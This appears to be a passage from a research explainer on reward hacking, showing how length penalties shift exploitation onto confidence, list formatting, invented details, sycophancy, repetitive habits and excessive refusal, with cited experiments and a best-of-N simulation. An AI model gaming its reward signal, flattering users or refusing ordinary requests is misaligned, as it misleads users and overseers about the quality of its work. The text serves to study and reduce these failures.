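The last two rows resemble substitution inside a reward model. OffsetBias trained FsfairX further on data meant to remove several biases, but formatting bias was not among them. The preference for bold text weakened, while the preference for lists grew by 15.5 points, more than chance is likely to explain with 200 pairs. The comparison can't show whether removing the other biases caused this increase or whether the new data contained more lists among the preferred answers.

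Such preferences are easy to create by accident. Zhang and colleagues started with a training set that contained no lists and added pairs favouring lists, equal to 0.7% of the set. The reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. They also found that best-of-N and DPO readily exploit formatting preferences, because adding a list is easier than improving the content. These reward models date from 2024, and current ones may have different preferences.

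Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in the GRPO experiment, has other weaknesses. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a separate 2026 audit in which the model favoured 10 of 17 tested features that a stronger AI judge disfavoured, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. The audit did not test confidence, and training won't necessarily produce a feature just because the reward model favours it.

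Side effects can also vary in direction. In 2025, Miao and colleagues applied a similar length penalty to three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, using PPO and a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal, almost the opposite of overconfidence. They did not compare the number of refusals with an unpenalised model's, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

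A length penalty might also increase sycophancy, because sycophantic answers can be shorter. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault. After accounting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, perhaps because it tested a different behaviour, whether the model gave up a correct answer when challenged. A correlation with length is therefore a reason to measure a feature, but it is not enough to predict how training will change that feature.

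The clearest example of exploitation moving to other features after a fix involves corrective training data rather than a length penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The language model developed repetitive habits, such as starting about 60% of replies with "Okay". The researchers collected examples of these habits and added about 15,000 corrective pairs to the reward model's 30,000 original ones. When they trained against the new reward model, its scores again kept rising while results on an external counselling benchmark rose and then fell. Most of the habits were different this time. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on a fixed test set, 78.5% and 78.6%, so the new exploits could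 not have been predicted from that test.

Penalties can still limit the harm from exploitation if they are updated repeatedly. In their main experiment, Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for new exploits every five training steps and write a penalty for each one. Another model checked every reply and subtracted 0.5 points for each exploit it found. Exploitation kept appearing in new forms, but late in training the penalised model scored 3.84 on the benchmark, compared with 3.39 for training on the reward model alone. Two other AI judges also preferred the penalised model.

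### Penalties that apply only to good answers

Some developers penalise length only after an answer has passed a quality check. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) compares several such designs for a shopping system. The system's model reads a customer's recent activity, writes reasoning and predicts the customer's next search query. All versions started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps.

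| Reward design | Median reasoning tokens | Query quality | Unusable outputs | Grounding in customer's behaviour | Quality of expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52 | 65.5% | 8.5% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality only | 62 | 73.2% | 3.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Same length penalty for every answer | 0 | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Penalty on good answers over a fixed limit | 42 | 74.0% | 3.0% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
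| The same, with a limit for each input | 24 | 75.2% | 2.7% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Full design | 14 | 78.6% | 1.6% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The uniform penalty looked successful at first, when quality reached 72.8% with a median of six reasoning tokens. With more training, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and wrote fluent queries with little connection to the customer's behaviour. This seems better described as overcorrection than substitution, since fluent wording is normally desirable in a search query, but it shows the same danger of judging by surface features.

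The full design sets a length limit for each input, based on the shorter answers that pass the quality check, and penalises only the tokens above it. For an answer that passes, the reward is

$$R = Q\,e^{-\lambda C}$$

where $Q$ is the quality score and $C$ is the excess length as a fraction of the limit. An answer within the limit gains nothing from being even shorter. Multiplying also means that brevity cannot add to a poor answer's reward, and further rules limit the penalty when it would reverse a clear difference in quality.

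The improvement is large, but the AI model that judged quality in the final comparison also supplied part of the training reward. Features that this judge wrongly favours could have increased without lowering the reported quality. A gate based on a biased score has the same weakness. In the opening example, a gate that admits any answer with a reward above 0.8 would admit the blunt answer, because its reward of 0.9 includes the confidence bonus.

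Checks that run code are much harder to fool. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find bugs in competition programs by producing inputs that make them fail. Their length penalty applied only to highly rewarded attempts that were longer than most of the best attempts at the same task, and only when at least a quarter of the attempts shared the top reward. The second condition protected rare successes on hard tasks.

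Even so, leaving the penalty on throughout training reduced the median response from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. The model also took fewer turns to investigate each program, so it probably searched less thoroughly. Without length control, responses grew, more attempts timed out and the average reward eventually declined. Deng and colleagues avoided that decline by switching the penalty on and off in phases. A confident tone could not have earned a reward in this task, because the model's input had to make the program fail.

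Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, also trained a small coding agent with a penalty based on the logarithm of length. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 37.2% to 61.5%. The new training tasks probably account for much of that gain, so the result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. It does show that an agent can improve a lot under a length penalty when tests check the outcome.

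### Does substitution occur in decoding?

The substitution in the GRPO experiment arose in training, which changed the language model, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when best-of-N or guided search uses a length-corrected reward with an unchanged model. The closest evidence from decoding comes from early speech recognition, where a reward meant to prevent short transcripts led to repetition. Mudgal and colleagues' length penalty in guided decoding kept replies from growing but lowered their win rate, which could result from either substitution or overcorrection.

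There is no obvious reason why best-of-N should be immune. Suppose quality, length and confidence are normally distributed across the answers to one prompt, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. Length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, because hedging adds tokens, and quality is independent of both. The reward is quality plus 0.5 times length plus 0.3 times confidence. The table shows the average features of the answer that best-of-100 selects.

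| Length penalty | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.80 | +0.11 | +2.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.36 | +0.72 | +2.40 |
| 1.0 | −1.34 | +1.13 | +2.05 |

Without the correction, the reward for length largely cancels the reward for confidence. A penalty of 0.5 exactly removes the reward for length, and the winner becomes much more confident. Quality also rises slightly, so this is contaminated success. Doubling the penalty lowers quality below its uncorrected level, so that is substitution. The confidence bonus explains only part of the rise in confidence. With the doubled penalty and no bonus, the winner's confidence would still be 0.56 standard deviations above average.

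As with length itself, the side effects of penalising length could be larger in guided search than in best-of-N, and larger still in training, which can make a rare style common.

Testing for substitution is easier in best-of-N than in training, because both versions of the reward can be applied to the same samples. A developer can draw a set of answers to each prompt, select one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, and compare them. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeating the test with language models from two different families. Developers should measure quality independently of the reward model. They could use accuracy against known answers for factual questions, and ratings by people who have not seen the rewards for advice.

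The developer should also try several penalty strengths. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 improves quality but a penalty of 1.0 reduces it, so 1.0 is too strong. If even a weak penalty lowers quality, length probably carries useful information that the correction removes. The developer can test whether a reward for confidence contributes to the harm by repeating the selection with that reward removed as well. If the selected answers are then more accurate at the same length, the confidence reward was causing some of the harm.
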